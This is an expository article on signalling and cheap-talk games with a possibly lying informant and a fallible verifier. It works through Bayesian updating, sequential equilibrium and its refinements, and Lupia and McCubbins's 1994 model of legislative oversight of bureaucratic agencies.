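# Signalling games with a possibly lying informant and a verifier: belief updating, sequential equilibrium and the value of independent oversight

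## What is the problem, and what does a reader need to know first?

A signalling game is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose. One player knows something that a second player doesn't. The first player moves, and the second draws conclusions from that move before choosing what to do. In some of these games the first player may lie, and a third party may or may not expose the lie. In 1994 the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins built such a game to find out whether an elected legislature can control government agencies that know far more than it does.

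Suppose the US Environmental Protection Agency proposes a new limit on an industrial chemical. Congress can let the rule stand or use the fast procedure in the 1996 Congressional Review Act to strike it down. Most members have little idea what the limit will do to health or to prices. The agency knows, but it wrote the rule and may be biased towards it. A trade association, which also knows, tells members that the rule is better than what is in force now. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, may or may not publish findings before the vote. Congress has to decide how far to believe the association, and what to infer if the GAO publishes nothing.

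### Delegation and hidden knowledge

Congress is the principal, which has the authority to accept or reject, and the agency is the agent, to which Congress delegates work. Delegation saves effort because the agency is the expert, but that expertise also makes delegation risky. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, trace the worry to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that bureaucracies enlarge their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. On their reading of Weber, a legislature that delegates to experts has in effect abdicated. Other scholars argued nearly the opposite, that legislatures stay in charge because they set budgets, screen appointees and punish agencies that stray. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, objected that both camps had assumed their answers instead of deriving them. A legislature gains little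 from the power to punish if it cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones.

The danger is narrower than Weber's version suggests, though. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Who Controls?* that the principal can end up worse off than under the existing policy only if the agent proposes something bad for her and she knows too little to reject it. A well-informed principal turns down what a hostile agent offers, and an ignorant principal with a well-meaning agent loses only the good proposals she rejects by mistake.

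Picking an agent with the right aims would therefore solve the problem, but aims are hard to observe, so the principal must rely mostly on what she can find out. She can study the question herself, but that takes time (years, for something like tax policy) and loses much of the benefit of delegating. She can ask the agent, who has the facts but may have a reason to hide them. Or she can ask somebody else who knows.

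### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, had already argued for relying on third parties. They divided congressional oversight into two kinds. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do to find and deter violations of its goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of violating congressional goals and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

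The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still distinguishes patrols from alarms. Its example of a patrol is the annual budget hearing, at which committee members question agency heads. Its example of an alarm dates from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general (a department's internal investigator) reported that veterans had died while on waiting lists for care. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

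Legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. Magazinnik (2020) tells MIT students in *Class 11* that interest groups bear the cost of monitoring, and that legislators spend time only on matters that constituents care about, where they can claim credit. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress keeps considerable control over the bureaucracy even when it seems to be doing little.

That conclusion depends heavily on the honesty of whoever pulls the alarm. A trade association that would lose money under a good rule has an incentive to call it a bad one. McCubbins returned to the problem with Lupia ten years later. They observe that if everyone knew all reports to be true, the legislature would only have to give people incentives to become informed and to report. But people can also lie, which in their account takes an opportunity and a motive. Every act of communication provides the opportunity,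 so the legislature has to consider the informant's motive, which it may not know.

Later models give further reasons to doubt alarms. Cameron and Gordon (2021) review several in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. In one, an agency's client complains when the agency refuses a benefit and keeps quiet when it grants one, whether or not the decision was right. In another, a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. Cameron and Gordon's own analysis concerns elections, where the challenger has the strongest incentive to raise an alarm about the incumbent. They find that the challenger's warning can be very informative, but only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise, the incumbent calls it a fraud and voters often disregard it. The 1994 game provides a check through a verifier who reveals the truth with a known probability.

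### Signalling, cheap talk and babbling

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard signalling game, which has two players. A sender learns some fact and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the fact, and chooses an action. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, an employer can see a worker's education but not the worker's ability. If studying is harder for less able workers, they will not find it worthwhile to get as much education as abler ones, so education becomes evidence of ability.

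Spence's signal works because it is expensive to fake. Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send and that nobody can check, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that must place a worker, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she tells the firm how able she is, and the firm believes her because they both want her in the right job. Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say that her ability is high whether or not it is, so the firm learns nothing from her message.

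An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Even the friendly version has an equilibrium in which the firm ignores everything Sally says. Because the firm ignores her, Sally loses nothing by talking at random, and random talk gives the firm no reason to listen. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd where interests coincide. They argue that people who share a language begin with the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right as a description of people, but it is an extra assumption, because the definition of equilibrium alone does not exclude babbling.

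Most informants are neither wholly friendly nor wholly hostile. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission* (usually cited as Crawford and Sobel), model a sender who knows a number and wants the receiver to act on a somewhat higher one. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver took exact reports at face value, the sender would overstate them. He can credibly say which of several ranges the number falls in, provided the ranges are wide enough that claiming the next one up would lead to a higher action than he wants. An example in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, can be used to calculate how much he can convey. The number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's ideal. If the sender wants an action 0.1 above the truth, the most he can convey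 is whether the number lies below or above 0.3. (A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, and the receiver's two responses, 0.15 and 0.65, are equally far from it.) If he wants an action 0.25 above the truth, he can convey nothing. So the sender conveys less as interests diverge, at least in the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such range-reporting equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

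### Bayes' rule

Working out how much a principal learns from a message requires a rule for revising beliefs. Lupia and McCubbins, like nearly everyone who works on these games, use Bayes' rule. It takes the principal from a prior, the probability she assigns before she hears the message, to a posterior, the probability she assigns afterwards.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 2 to 3 that a proposal is better mean two chances that it is better for every three that it is worse, which is a probability of 2/5. Bayes' rule then says:

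posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the message if the proposal is better ÷ probability of the message if the proposal is worse)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the message is when the proposal is better than when it is worse.

Suppose Congress thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the chemical rule is better than the existing policy, so the prior odds are 2 to 3. Suppose also that the trade association praises 90 per cent of the rules that are better for Congress and 30 per cent of those that are worse. The likelihood ratio of praise is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so the posterior odds are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, and the posterior is two thirds. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 rules, 40 are better and the association praises 36 of them; 60 are worse and it praises 18 of those. Of the 54 rules it praises, 36, or two thirds,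 are better. If the association had instead called the rule worse, the likelihood ratio would have been 10 ÷ 70, the posterior odds 2 to 21, and the posterior just under 9 per cent.

The association in this example lies about 22 of every 100 rules, praising 18 bad ones and condemning 4 good ones, but Congress still learns a lot from it. A message is uninformative only when its likelihood ratio is 1. If the association praised every rule, its praise would leave Congress's belief at 40 per cent, as under babbling. The same updating rule applies to events other than speech. If an auditor is more likely to keep quiet about good proposals than about bad ones, silence also has a likelihood ratio, and Congress should treat it as evidence that a proposal is good.

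In real life, the principal isn't given the 90 and the 30. In a game they come from the informant's strategy, which depends on how he expects the principal to respond, and her response depends on what she will believe. So we have to solve for beliefs and strategies together. Lupia and McCubbins do this with a variant of sequential equilibrium, a solution concept from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) that requires strategies to be best responses and beliefs to be consistent with those strategies.

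### A game with two states and two messages

All these pieces fit into one small game. It starts after the agent has made a proposal and goes as follows.

1. Chance settles two things independently. The proposal is better for the principal than the existing policy with probability *b*, and worse otherwise. The informant shares the principal's interests with probability *c*; otherwise he wants the opposite, so that he would like her to accept a worse proposal and reject a better one.
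2. The informant, who knows how both draws came out, says "better" or "worse". He is free to lie. The principal knows only *b* and *c*.
3. The verifier reveals the truth with probability *v* and otherwise says nothing. In the basic version the principal can see which of these has happened. An informant whose lie the verifier exposes pays a penalty *t*.
4. The principal may pay *m* to check the facts herself.
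5. She accepts the proposal or rejects it in favour of the existing policy.

The principal gains 1 if she accepts a better proposal, loses 1 if she accepts a worse one, and gets 0 if she keeps the existing policy. She therefore accepts when her posterior probability that the proposal is better is above one half. At exactly one half she keeps the existing policy, a tie-breaking convention from Lupia and McCubbins. An informant with opposed interests gains *g* if the principal believes his lie and acts on it, while one who shares her interests has nothing to gain from such a lie.

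| Symbol | Meaning | In the chemical case |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Prior probability that the proposal is better for the principal | Congress's first guess about the rule |
| *c* | Probability that the informant shares the principal's interests | How likely it is that the trade association wants what Congress wants |
| *v* | Probability that the verifier reveals the truth | The chance that the auditor reports before the vote |
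| *t* | Penalty the informant pays when the verifier exposes his lie | Lost access to members, or a legal sanction |
| *g* | What the informant gains if the principal believes his lie and acts on it | The money at stake for the association's firms |
| *m* | What it costs the principal to check the facts herself | Hearings, staff time and expert studies |

If *v* and *t* are zero and *m* is too high for the principal ever to pay, the game reduces to cheap talk. Raising *v* directly lets the principal see the truth more often. It may also indirectly make the informant less likely to lie, because he risks exposure, but he can weigh *t* against *g* only if he knows how large *v* is.

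The game simplifies a good deal. Lupia and McCubbins place policies on a line, so a proposal can be slightly better or much worse, whereas here there are only two possibilities. The players meet once, and an informant's concern for his reputation enters only through *t*. In both games the verifier is not a player, because it has no interests and makes no choices. Whenever it reports, its report is correct.

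## What does sequential equilibrium require of the principal's beliefs?

Suppose Congress knows that the trade association shares its interests (*c* = 1), thinks the chemical rule has a 60 per cent chance of being better, and imposes no penalty for lying. We would expect the association to tell the truth and Congress to believe it. But there is also a Nash equilibrium, the basic kind of equilibrium, in which the association calls every rule better and Congress accepts the rule unless the auditor shows it to be worse. If the association called a rule worse, Congress would accept that rule whatever the auditor published.

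Given those plans, the association does well to call a bad rule "better", because the auditor then has some chance of stopping it. Congress never hears "worse", so its plan for that report does not lower its payoff. But the plan is absurd, because Congress would be accepting a rule that the auditor had just shown to be worse, and losing 1 instead of getting 0.

The same defect appears in simpler settings. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies a seller who names a price and a buyer who takes it or leaves it. There is always a Nash equilibrium with no trade. If the buyer plans to refuse every price, the seller loses nothing by naming a ridiculous one, and if the seller does so, the buyer never has to refuse a bargain.

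### Assessments and the two conditions on them

Nash equilibrium requires a player's decisions to be optimal only in situations that arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. In other situations, called off-path, she can plan to act against her own interest. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) required every decision, including those off-path, to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Whether a decision is optimal depends on what the player believes when she makes it, so they defined an equilibrium to include beliefs as well as strategies.

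Their definitions use information sets, which are groups of points in the game that the player who must move cannot tell apart. When Congress has heard "better" and the auditor has published nothing, Congress's information set contains four points, because the rule may be better or worse and the association may be friendly or opposed.

An assessment is a pair (σ, μ). The players' strategies, σ, give the probability of each action at every information set. Their beliefs, μ, give the probability that the player who moves at an information set assigns to each point in it.

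An assessment is sequentially rational if, for every player *i*, every information set *H* at which *i* moves, and every alternative strategy τ that *i* could follow,

expected payoff to *i* at *H* from σ ≥ expected payoff to *i* at *H* from switching to τ,

where μ supplies the probabilities at *H* and the other players keep to σ.

A sequential equilibrium is an assessment (σ, μ) that is sequentially rational and consistent. The assessment is consistent if there is a sequence of strategy profiles σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … that converges to σ, where each profile gives every action a positive probability and the beliefs derived from the profiles by Bayes' rule converge to μ.

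Sequential rationality requires a player to compare whole plans. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, gives an example in which each of a player's two choices is best while the other stays fixed, yet changing both raises her payoff from 1 to 2. Congress likewise has to weigh the cost *m* of checking the facts together with what it would do with the answer, because hearings look worthless if it plans to accept the rule whatever it learns.

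Sequential rationality alone rules out the absurd threat. Once the auditor has shown that the rule is worse, Congress's information set contains only worse rules, so no belief could justify accepting. Consistency matters when the right choice depends on a belief that the evidence does not determine.

### An off-path belief as a limit of mistakes

Under the original prior of 40 per cent, consider an association that calls every rule better, whether it is friendly or opposed. Congress learns nothing from this message and keeps the existing policy. If the association unexpectedly calls a rule worse, Bayes' rule cannot give Congress an updated belief. That message had zero probability whether the rule was better or worse, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

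Kreps and Wilson's method is to let the association make mistakes. Suppose it says "worse" by accident with a small probability ε when the rule is better and 3ε when the rule is worse. Then the probability that the rule is better, given the message, is

0.4ε ÷ (0.4ε + 0.6 × 3ε) = 0.4 ÷ 2.2 = 2/11, or about 0.18.

The ε cancels, so the belief stays at 2/11 as the mistakes become rarer, and 2/11 is the limit. Other mistakes produce other limits:

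- If the association slips equally often in both cases, the belief is 0.4, the same as the prior.
- With probabilities of 3ε when the rule is better and 2ε when it is worse, the belief is 0.5.
- With ε when the rule is better and ε² when it is worse, the belief is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6ε), which tends to 1.

Each of these mistakes has a probability equal to a constant times a power of ε. Streufert (2007), in *Characterizing Consistency with Monomials*, shows that it is enough to consider mistakes of this form, and also repairs an error in Kreps and Wilson's proofs.

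The odds the principal assigns after an off-path message equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two mistake probabilities. That ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, so consistency allows any belief from 0 to 1 when the principal has seen only the message. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, notes more generally that in a standard signalling game, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium (a looser concept, which applies Bayes' rule without using mistakes) is also a sequential equilibrium.

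A consistent belief must also fit with the rest of the equilibrium. If Congress heard "worse" and put the chance that the rule is good above one half, it would accept the rule. A friendly association with a good rule would then say "worse" to get it accepted, so the proposed strategies would not be an equilibrium. Beliefs of 0.18, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 are all consistent, but only the first three support the equilibrium.

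This freedom has large effects when the message also has direct consequences, as a price does. In one of Durvasula and Roughgarden's examples, the seller of an item learns only whether its quality is below some threshold, and the buyer learns nothing. In one sequential equilibrium, the buyer takes any offer to sell, including offers nobody was expected to make, as a sign of low quality, so sellers with good news withdraw. If bad news comes one time in ten, their formulas imply that trade achieves less than 1 per cent of the possible gains. The same market has other equilibria that achieve a fixed share of the gains no matter how rare bad news is.

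### What a noisy verifier adds

So far the verifier has never erred, so its report has determined what the principal should believe. Suppose instead that the auditor reports before every vote and is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. The association unexpectedly says "worse", and the auditor then reports "worse" too.

Let *x* be the probability of the association's mistake when the rule is better, and *y* its probability when the rule is worse. The odds that the rule is better are now

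(0.4*x* ÷ 0.6*y*) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9).

The first factor is the odds after the message alone, which can take any value. The second is fixed at 1/9. The association sends its message without seeing the auditor's report, so its mistakes cannot depend on the report and do not change the auditor's error rate. Congress's belief must therefore equal some belief based on the message alone, updated by the accuracy of the report. If the message-based belief is 0.5, the odds fall from 1 to 1/9 and the belief falls to 0.1. A report of "better" would have raised the belief to 0.9.

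| Belief after the unexpected message alone | Belief after a report of "worse" | Belief after a report of "better" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires sequential rationality but doesn't impose this restriction. It applies Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path, so after an unexpected message it allows any probability in any cell of the last two columns. Congress could believe 0.9 after a report of "worse" and 0.1 after a report of "better", and so treat each of its auditor's reports as evidence for the opposite.

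Consistency restricts how the beliefs in the table fit together but does not determine any one of them, since a suitable message-based belief can produce any probability after a report of "worse". The odds after a report of "better" must be 81 times the odds after a report of "worse", unless the message has already made Congress certain, in which case no fallible report can change its belief. If the auditor sometimes publishes nothing, and does so equally often for good and bad rules, the first column is what Congress believes after silence, and the other two follow from it.

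Durvasula and Roughgarden include the same requirement in their definition for buyers with private information. When a buyer sees a price that no seller was supposed to name, her belief must come from applying Bayes' rule to a sequence of mistakes that is the same whatever private information she has.

The difference can change the model's predictions. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson 2025) gives an example, which we can recast with an official and a legislature. A rule is equally likely to be good or bad. The official does not know which, and he chooses a test for it. The legislature sees his choice of test and the result. It gains 1 by approving a good rule, loses 2 by approving a bad one and gets 0 by refusing. The official always wants approval.

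The official's best test is a lenient one that passes every good rule and half of the bad ones. A rule that passes is good with probability 2/3, which is just enough for the legislature to approve it, so he wins approval 75 per cent of the time. A perfectly accurate test would win it only 50 per cent of the time. Yet in one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium he chooses the accurate test, because the legislature would treat a pass on the lenient test as proof that the rule is bad. That inference makes no sense, since the official knew nothing about the rule when he picked the test. If he chooses from a finite list of tests, sequential equilibrium rules the inference out and predicts a test close to the lenient one.

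I think consistency matters to the study of oversight mainly because it limits what the principal can believe after a surprise. If she could draw any conclusion, she could threaten to misread the evidence, and almost any auditing arrangement could look effective.

### Kreps and Ramey's objection, and what others put in its place

Kreps and Wilson admitted doubts about their definition in their 1982 paper. Bonanno's textbook quotes a harsher judgement from Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called consistency "a rather opaque technical assumption". It is hard to say why a sensible person's beliefs should be the limit of beliefs calculated by supposing that players make mistakes with smaller and smaller probability.

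Kreps and Wilson had offered a more natural reading, which they called structural consistency. A player who reaches an unexpected point in the game drops her old theory of how the others are playing and adopts a new one, and her beliefs follow from the new theory by Bayes' rule. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs always have this property, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that some consistent beliefs do not follow from any single alternative theory. In other cases a suitable theory exists but conflicts with sequential rationality, because the player must suppose that the others have followed a different strategy until now and will keep to the original one from here on.

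Both difficulties disappear if the player may hold a mixture of theories. But the mixture makes different opponents' deviations correlated, so one opponent's deviation becomes evidence about another's. Once this correlation is allowed, it is hard to see why other kinds should be forbidden, including some that consistency excludes. Kreps and Ramey concluded that "no single alternate notion" of consistent beliefs seemed ideal.

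The objection matters little in the small game here, because only the informant can surprise the principal, and he speaks once. The belief of 2/11 follows from a single alternative theory, for instance that the association condemns 10 per cent of good rules and 30 per cent of bad ones, and the informant makes no later move that could contradict that theory. The objection may matter more in larger games, where both the agent's proposal and the informant's message can be unexpected.

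Two later proposals try to keep what is useful in consistency without taking limits. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, starts from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Bonanno ranks all possible courses of play by plausibility instead of using mistakes. An action leaves the plausibility of a course of play unchanged if the strategy gives that action positive probability, and lowers it otherwise. At each information set, the player gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible courses of play in it.

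A principal who finds good and bad rules equally plausible after a surprise must still think both possible after a fallible report, because chance moves never lower plausibility. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities. Every sequential equilibrium satisfies Bonanno's conditions, but some assessments satisfy them without being sequential equilibria. A second part, Bonanno (2014), gives the extra conditions that rule out those assessments.

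Watson's replacement, plain consistency, is more limited and is meant for people who build models. Watson notes that applied economists rarely use sequential equilibrium because the sequences are cumbersome to construct, because economists sometimes want to allow more beliefs than it permits, and because Kreps and Wilson's definition does not cover games with infinitely many actions. Myerson and Reny's *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals* (2020) extends the idea to some of those games. Plain consistency governs how a player's belief changes between two of her successive information sets.

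Suppose the principal regards two matters as independent, and what she learns amounts to one fact about each. She must then update on the two separately, using Bayes' rule for the first matter even if she had given the second fact probability zero. In the example of the official, his choice of test is a surprise, but the quality of the rule is a separate matter, so the legislature must judge the rule by the prior and the test result. Watson proves that under plain consistency the official always picks the lenient test, even with infinitely many tests to choose from.

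I would choose plain consistency for a model of auditing because it keeps the restriction that matters there and is easier to check. But any of these conditions would rule out treating a 90 per cent accurate report as evidence against what it says.

### Babbling is still an equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium does not rule out the babbling equilibrium when messages do not directly affect payoffs. If the association tosses a fair coin to choose its message and Congress ignores what it hears, neither can do better given the other's behaviour. Every message has positive probability, so Congress's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, and we need not assume mistakes to show that they are consistent.

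Stricter conditions on off-path beliefs do not rule out any equilibrium outcomes here. The best known is the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps (1987), under which the receiver attributes an unexpected message only to senders who could have gained by sending it. Zeng repeats Joseph Farrell's argument that any equilibrium outcome of a cheap-talk game can come from an equilibrium in which the sender uses every message some of the time, as with the coin. No message is then unexpected, so the conditions never apply.

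Zeng instead compares whole equilibria by asking which one the sender would want to play. Suppose a sender gets 3 if the receiver identifies him correctly, 0 if she mistakes him for someone else and 2 if she learns nothing. Zeng's criterion selects the equilibrium in which he reveals himself. If correct identification is worth only 1, it selects babbling, which also seems right, since he would rather stay hidden. However, the criterion does not single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model.

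Babbling depends on messages carrying no penalty. If an exposed lie were penalized and Congress ignored all messages, the association would risk the penalty by lying and gain nothing, so it would tell the truth. Congress would then be wrong to ignore its messages.

### Keeping the prior after a surprise

Lupia and McCubbins used a variant of sequential equilibrium in 1994, and in their 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, they adopted a specific rule for off-path beliefs. As Lupia (2004) states it in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, a principal who reaches an information set of probability zero ignores the speaker's signal, so her belief that the proposal is better stays at *b*. The economist Eric Rasmusen, who likes the rule, calls it by its common name, "passive conjectures".

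In the calculation with mistakes, the rule corresponds to an informant who slips equally often whether the proposal is better or worse. It therefore selects one of the beliefs that consistency allows, which is 0.4 in the chemical case. With a 90 per cent accurate auditor, the belief becomes 0.07 after a report of "worse" and 0.86 after a report of "better". *Is More Precise Word of Mouth Better for a High Quality Firm? (2021)* contains a rule of this kind for shoppers who see an unexpected price and also have private information about a product. Unless the price could benefit only one type of firm, they judge quality by their private information alone.

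The rule on beliefs does not determine whether talk is babbling or informative. If Congress would accept after one message and reject after the other, an association that knows the facts and cares about the outcome would send one message for good rules and the other for bad, so neither could be unexpected. When messages do not directly affect payoffs, a message can be off-path only if Congress would respond to it exactly as it responds to the others.

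Lupia and McCubbins select an equilibrium by adding two restrictions, which exclude babbling equilibria and equilibria in which both sides understand "better" to mean worse and vice versa. In the one equilibrium that remains, friendly informants tell the truth, opposed ones lie, and the principal believes what she hears. Like Farrell and Rabin's appeal to the usual meaning of words, these restrictions are assumptions about how people talk and are not part of sequential equilibrium.

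Passive conjectures may also be a poor description of how people reason. If a trade association that has praised every rule for twenty years suddenly condemns one, most legislators would suspect something is badly wrong with that rule. Under the 1998 rule, they would ignore the condemnation. Consistency allows either reaction, and which one is sensible depends on why the association broke its habit.

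## How does Lupia and McCubbins's 1994 model work?

The game with two kinds of proposal simplifies the one in Lupia and McCubbins's *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*. In their game, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, where 0 might mean no limit on a chemical and 1 a complete ban. They call the existing policy *sq* (for status quo) and the agent's proposal *o*. Each player has an ideal point on the line, and their payoff is minus the distance between that point and the resulting policy. A policy at *x* gives −|*x* − *P*| to a principal with ideal point *P* and −|*x* − *F*| to an informant with ideal point *F*.

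When policies are points on a line, whether the principal and the informant share an interest depends on what the agent has proposed. Suppose the existing policy is 0.2, the principal's ideal is 0.5 and the informant's is 0.1. The principal prefers any proposal between 0.2 and 0.8 to the existing policy, while the informant prefers only those between 0 and 0.2. They disagree about a proposal of 0.4, but they agree that 0.9 would be worse than 0.2. So the probability *c* of shared interests, which is fixed in the small game, here depends on where the principal thinks the proposal lies.

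### The moves

The players move in the same order as in the small game. Chance now draws the location of *o* on the line and the informant's ideal point *F*. The principal knows the distributions of both, but not the results of the draws. Everybody knows *P*, *sq* and all the costs. The informant's message "better" means that *o* is closer to *P* than *sq* is, and "worse" means that it is not. If the verifier speaks, it reveals the exact location of *o*, which the principal can also learn by paying *m* to check. Since the informant pays *t* only if he has lied and the verifier speaks, his expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*.

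Ties go against action. An informant lies, an agent proposes and a principal pays to check only if each strictly gains by it.

The verifier partly stands in for a second informant. Lupia and McCubbins included it to capture some of the effects of competition among several fire alarms without modelling each one's strategy.

Lupia and McCubbins limit the informant to two messages, whereas the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model can choose among any number. They defend this limit on the ground that legislators have little time for any one issue. Their principal, unlike Crawford and Sobel's receiver, is also unsure what the informant wants. She can use the informant's message to judge which policy is better. Combined with what she knows about penalties and costs, the message can also help her judge how far apart the two policies are.

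### Why small lies do not pay

An informant lies in order to change the outcome. The most he can gain by doing so is the difference between his distance from *o* and his distance from *sq*, and that can never exceed the distance between the two policies:

gain from a lie ≤ |*o* − *sq*|.

If *o* lies within *t* × *v* of the existing policy, the expected penalty is therefore at least as large as the gain, whatever the informant's ideal point, and he tells the truth. This is Lemma 1. Lupia and McCubbins write τ for the critical distance, which with these payoffs is simply *t* × *v*. (The lemma is cautious. A lie that the verifier exposes also fails to change the outcome, so lying is a little less attractive than the comparison suggests.)

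The principal can now rule out some positions for the proposal without knowing anything about the informant's aims. If she hears "better" and the verifier is silent, the proposal cannot be slightly worse than the existing policy, because no informant would risk the penalty for so small a gain. If she hears "worse", it cannot be slightly better. With *sq* at 0.2, *P* at 0.5 and an expected penalty of 0.1, "better" rules out positions from 0.1 up to 0.2, and "worse" rules out positions from just above 0.2 to 0.3.

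The principal cannot simply believe the message. She can conclude only that the informant either told the truth or expected to gain more from lying than he would lose by it. Lupia and McCubbins illustrate this with money in *Who Controls?* An informant gets $11 if the principal keeps the existing policy, $19 if she accepts a proposal X and $24 if she accepts a proposal Y, and a lie costs him $10. If X is bad for her, he will not call it "better", since he would spend $10 to gain $8. He would call a bad Y "better", since that gains him $13. So when she hears "better", she can infer that the agent has proposed Y, but not that Y is good for her.

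The principal's own loss from accepting *o* is also at most |*o* − *sq*|, so the interval covers exactly the proposals about which a mistake would harm her least. Lupia and McCubbins don't dwell on this drawback, which means that a small penalty may not deter the damaging lies.

### Four conditions for learning

Penalties are one of four things that can make an informant's message worth hearing. According to Lupia and McCubbins, they do not have to be large or certain, but the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing a liar who is caught and the size of the punishment must all be above zero.

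Costly action works by the same arithmetic. An agent who must spend something to make a proposal will do so only if he expects to gain more than he spends, and his gain also cannot exceed |*o* − *sq*|. The principal can therefore rule out an interval on both sides of the existing policy once she sees that a proposal exists (Proposition 3). Lupia and McCubbins's example is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which the Environmental Protection Agency had to write a rule requiring tests before it could write a rule restricting a substance. An agency that does both presumably wants more than a marginal change. But Congress can learn only about the size of the change from the cost, not its direction. A high cost also discourages useful proposals, and one high enough to stop every proposal amounts to not delegating.

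The principal gives more weight to the message "better" the more likely it is that the informant shares her ranking of the two policies. Lemma 2 covers the extreme cases. If everyone knows that they rank the policies the same way, he tells the truth and she believes him. If everyone knows that they rank them in opposite ways and there is no expected penalty, she should disregard what he says.

The possibility of verification is the fourth condition. A higher *v* lets her see *o* more often, and it can also make an informant worth hearing even if he meets none of the other conditions.

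Except in a few extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient for learning. If all of them are missing, however, the principal learns nothing from the informant. She must either pay for her own investigation or rely on her prior beliefs. If investigating costs too much, she may be unable to control the agent, as Weber feared.

### What the propositions establish

Propositions 1 and 2 concern the weight that the principal's posterior gives to the proposal's true location, minus the weight that her prior gives to it. Lupia and McCubbins state that this difference never falls as *t* rises and always grows as *v* rises. They present both propositions as consequences of Lemma 1, without proving them.

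Proposition 4 lists every way in which the agent's proposal can become policy:

- The verifier shows that it is better for the principal.
- The verifier is silent, the proposal suits both the principal and the informant, and she finds him credible. She accepts it, either at once or after checking.
- The verifier is silent and the proposal suits the informant but not the principal. She finds him credible and accepts without checking.
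- The verifier is silent, the informant has no influence, and her prior alone leads her to accept.
- The verifier is silent and the informant has no influence. She checks, and finds that the proposal is better.
- The verifier is silent, and the expected penalty is so large that the informant tells the truth about a good proposal even if he dislikes it.

A bad proposal can get through only when a credible informant deceives the principal or when she accepts on her prior. Lupia and McCubbins write in *Who Controls?* that delegation can leave the principal worse off only if the conditions for learning are absent and she cannot create them. Their own proposition contradicts this, because an informant can deceive her only if she has some reason to believe him, which means that at least one condition is present. The claim is not true of averages either. She accepts a proposal only when she expects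 to do better than *sq*, so on average she never loses by considering one.

Corollary 1 is the result that matters most for designing institutions. According to the corollary, an increase in the probability that the informant shares the principal's ranking, in *v* or in *t* × *v* never makes the principal less likely to make the choice she would have made had she known *o*.

This is not quite true of the number of right choices. Suppose the principal's ideal is 0.4 and the existing policy is 0.5. The proposal is at 0.44 with probability 90 per cent, which would be a small improvement, and at 1 with probability 10 per cent, which would be much worse. The informant's ideal is either 0.4, like hers, or 1, and there are no penalties. If the two ideals are equally likely, his message is uninformative. She accepts the proposal because her expected payoff is −0.096, slightly better than the −0.1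 from the existing policy, and she is right 90 per cent of the time.

If the informant now shares her ideal with probability 60 per cent, the proposal is still good with probability 86 per cent after "worse". The remaining 14 per cent chance of disaster brings her expected payoff from accepting down to −0.12, so she rejects. After "better" she accepts. She now follows every message and is right only 60 per cent of the time, but her average payoff improves from −0.096 to −0.088. She makes more mistakes with the better informant, but they are less harmful on average. The corollary still holds in this case if it is read as a claim about payoffs. The problem does not arise in the two-state game, where a mistake in either direction lowers her payoff by the same amount, so the number of right choices and the payoff move together.

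### The numerical example, recomputed

Lupia and McCubbins end their appendix with an example in which the agent is also a player. The principal's ideal point is 0.5, the existing policy is 0.2 and the agent's ideal point is 0.1. (In one place they mistakenly print 0.1 as the principal's ideal point.) The principal does not know the agent's ideal point and thinks it equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Keeping the existing policy gives her a payoff of −0.3.

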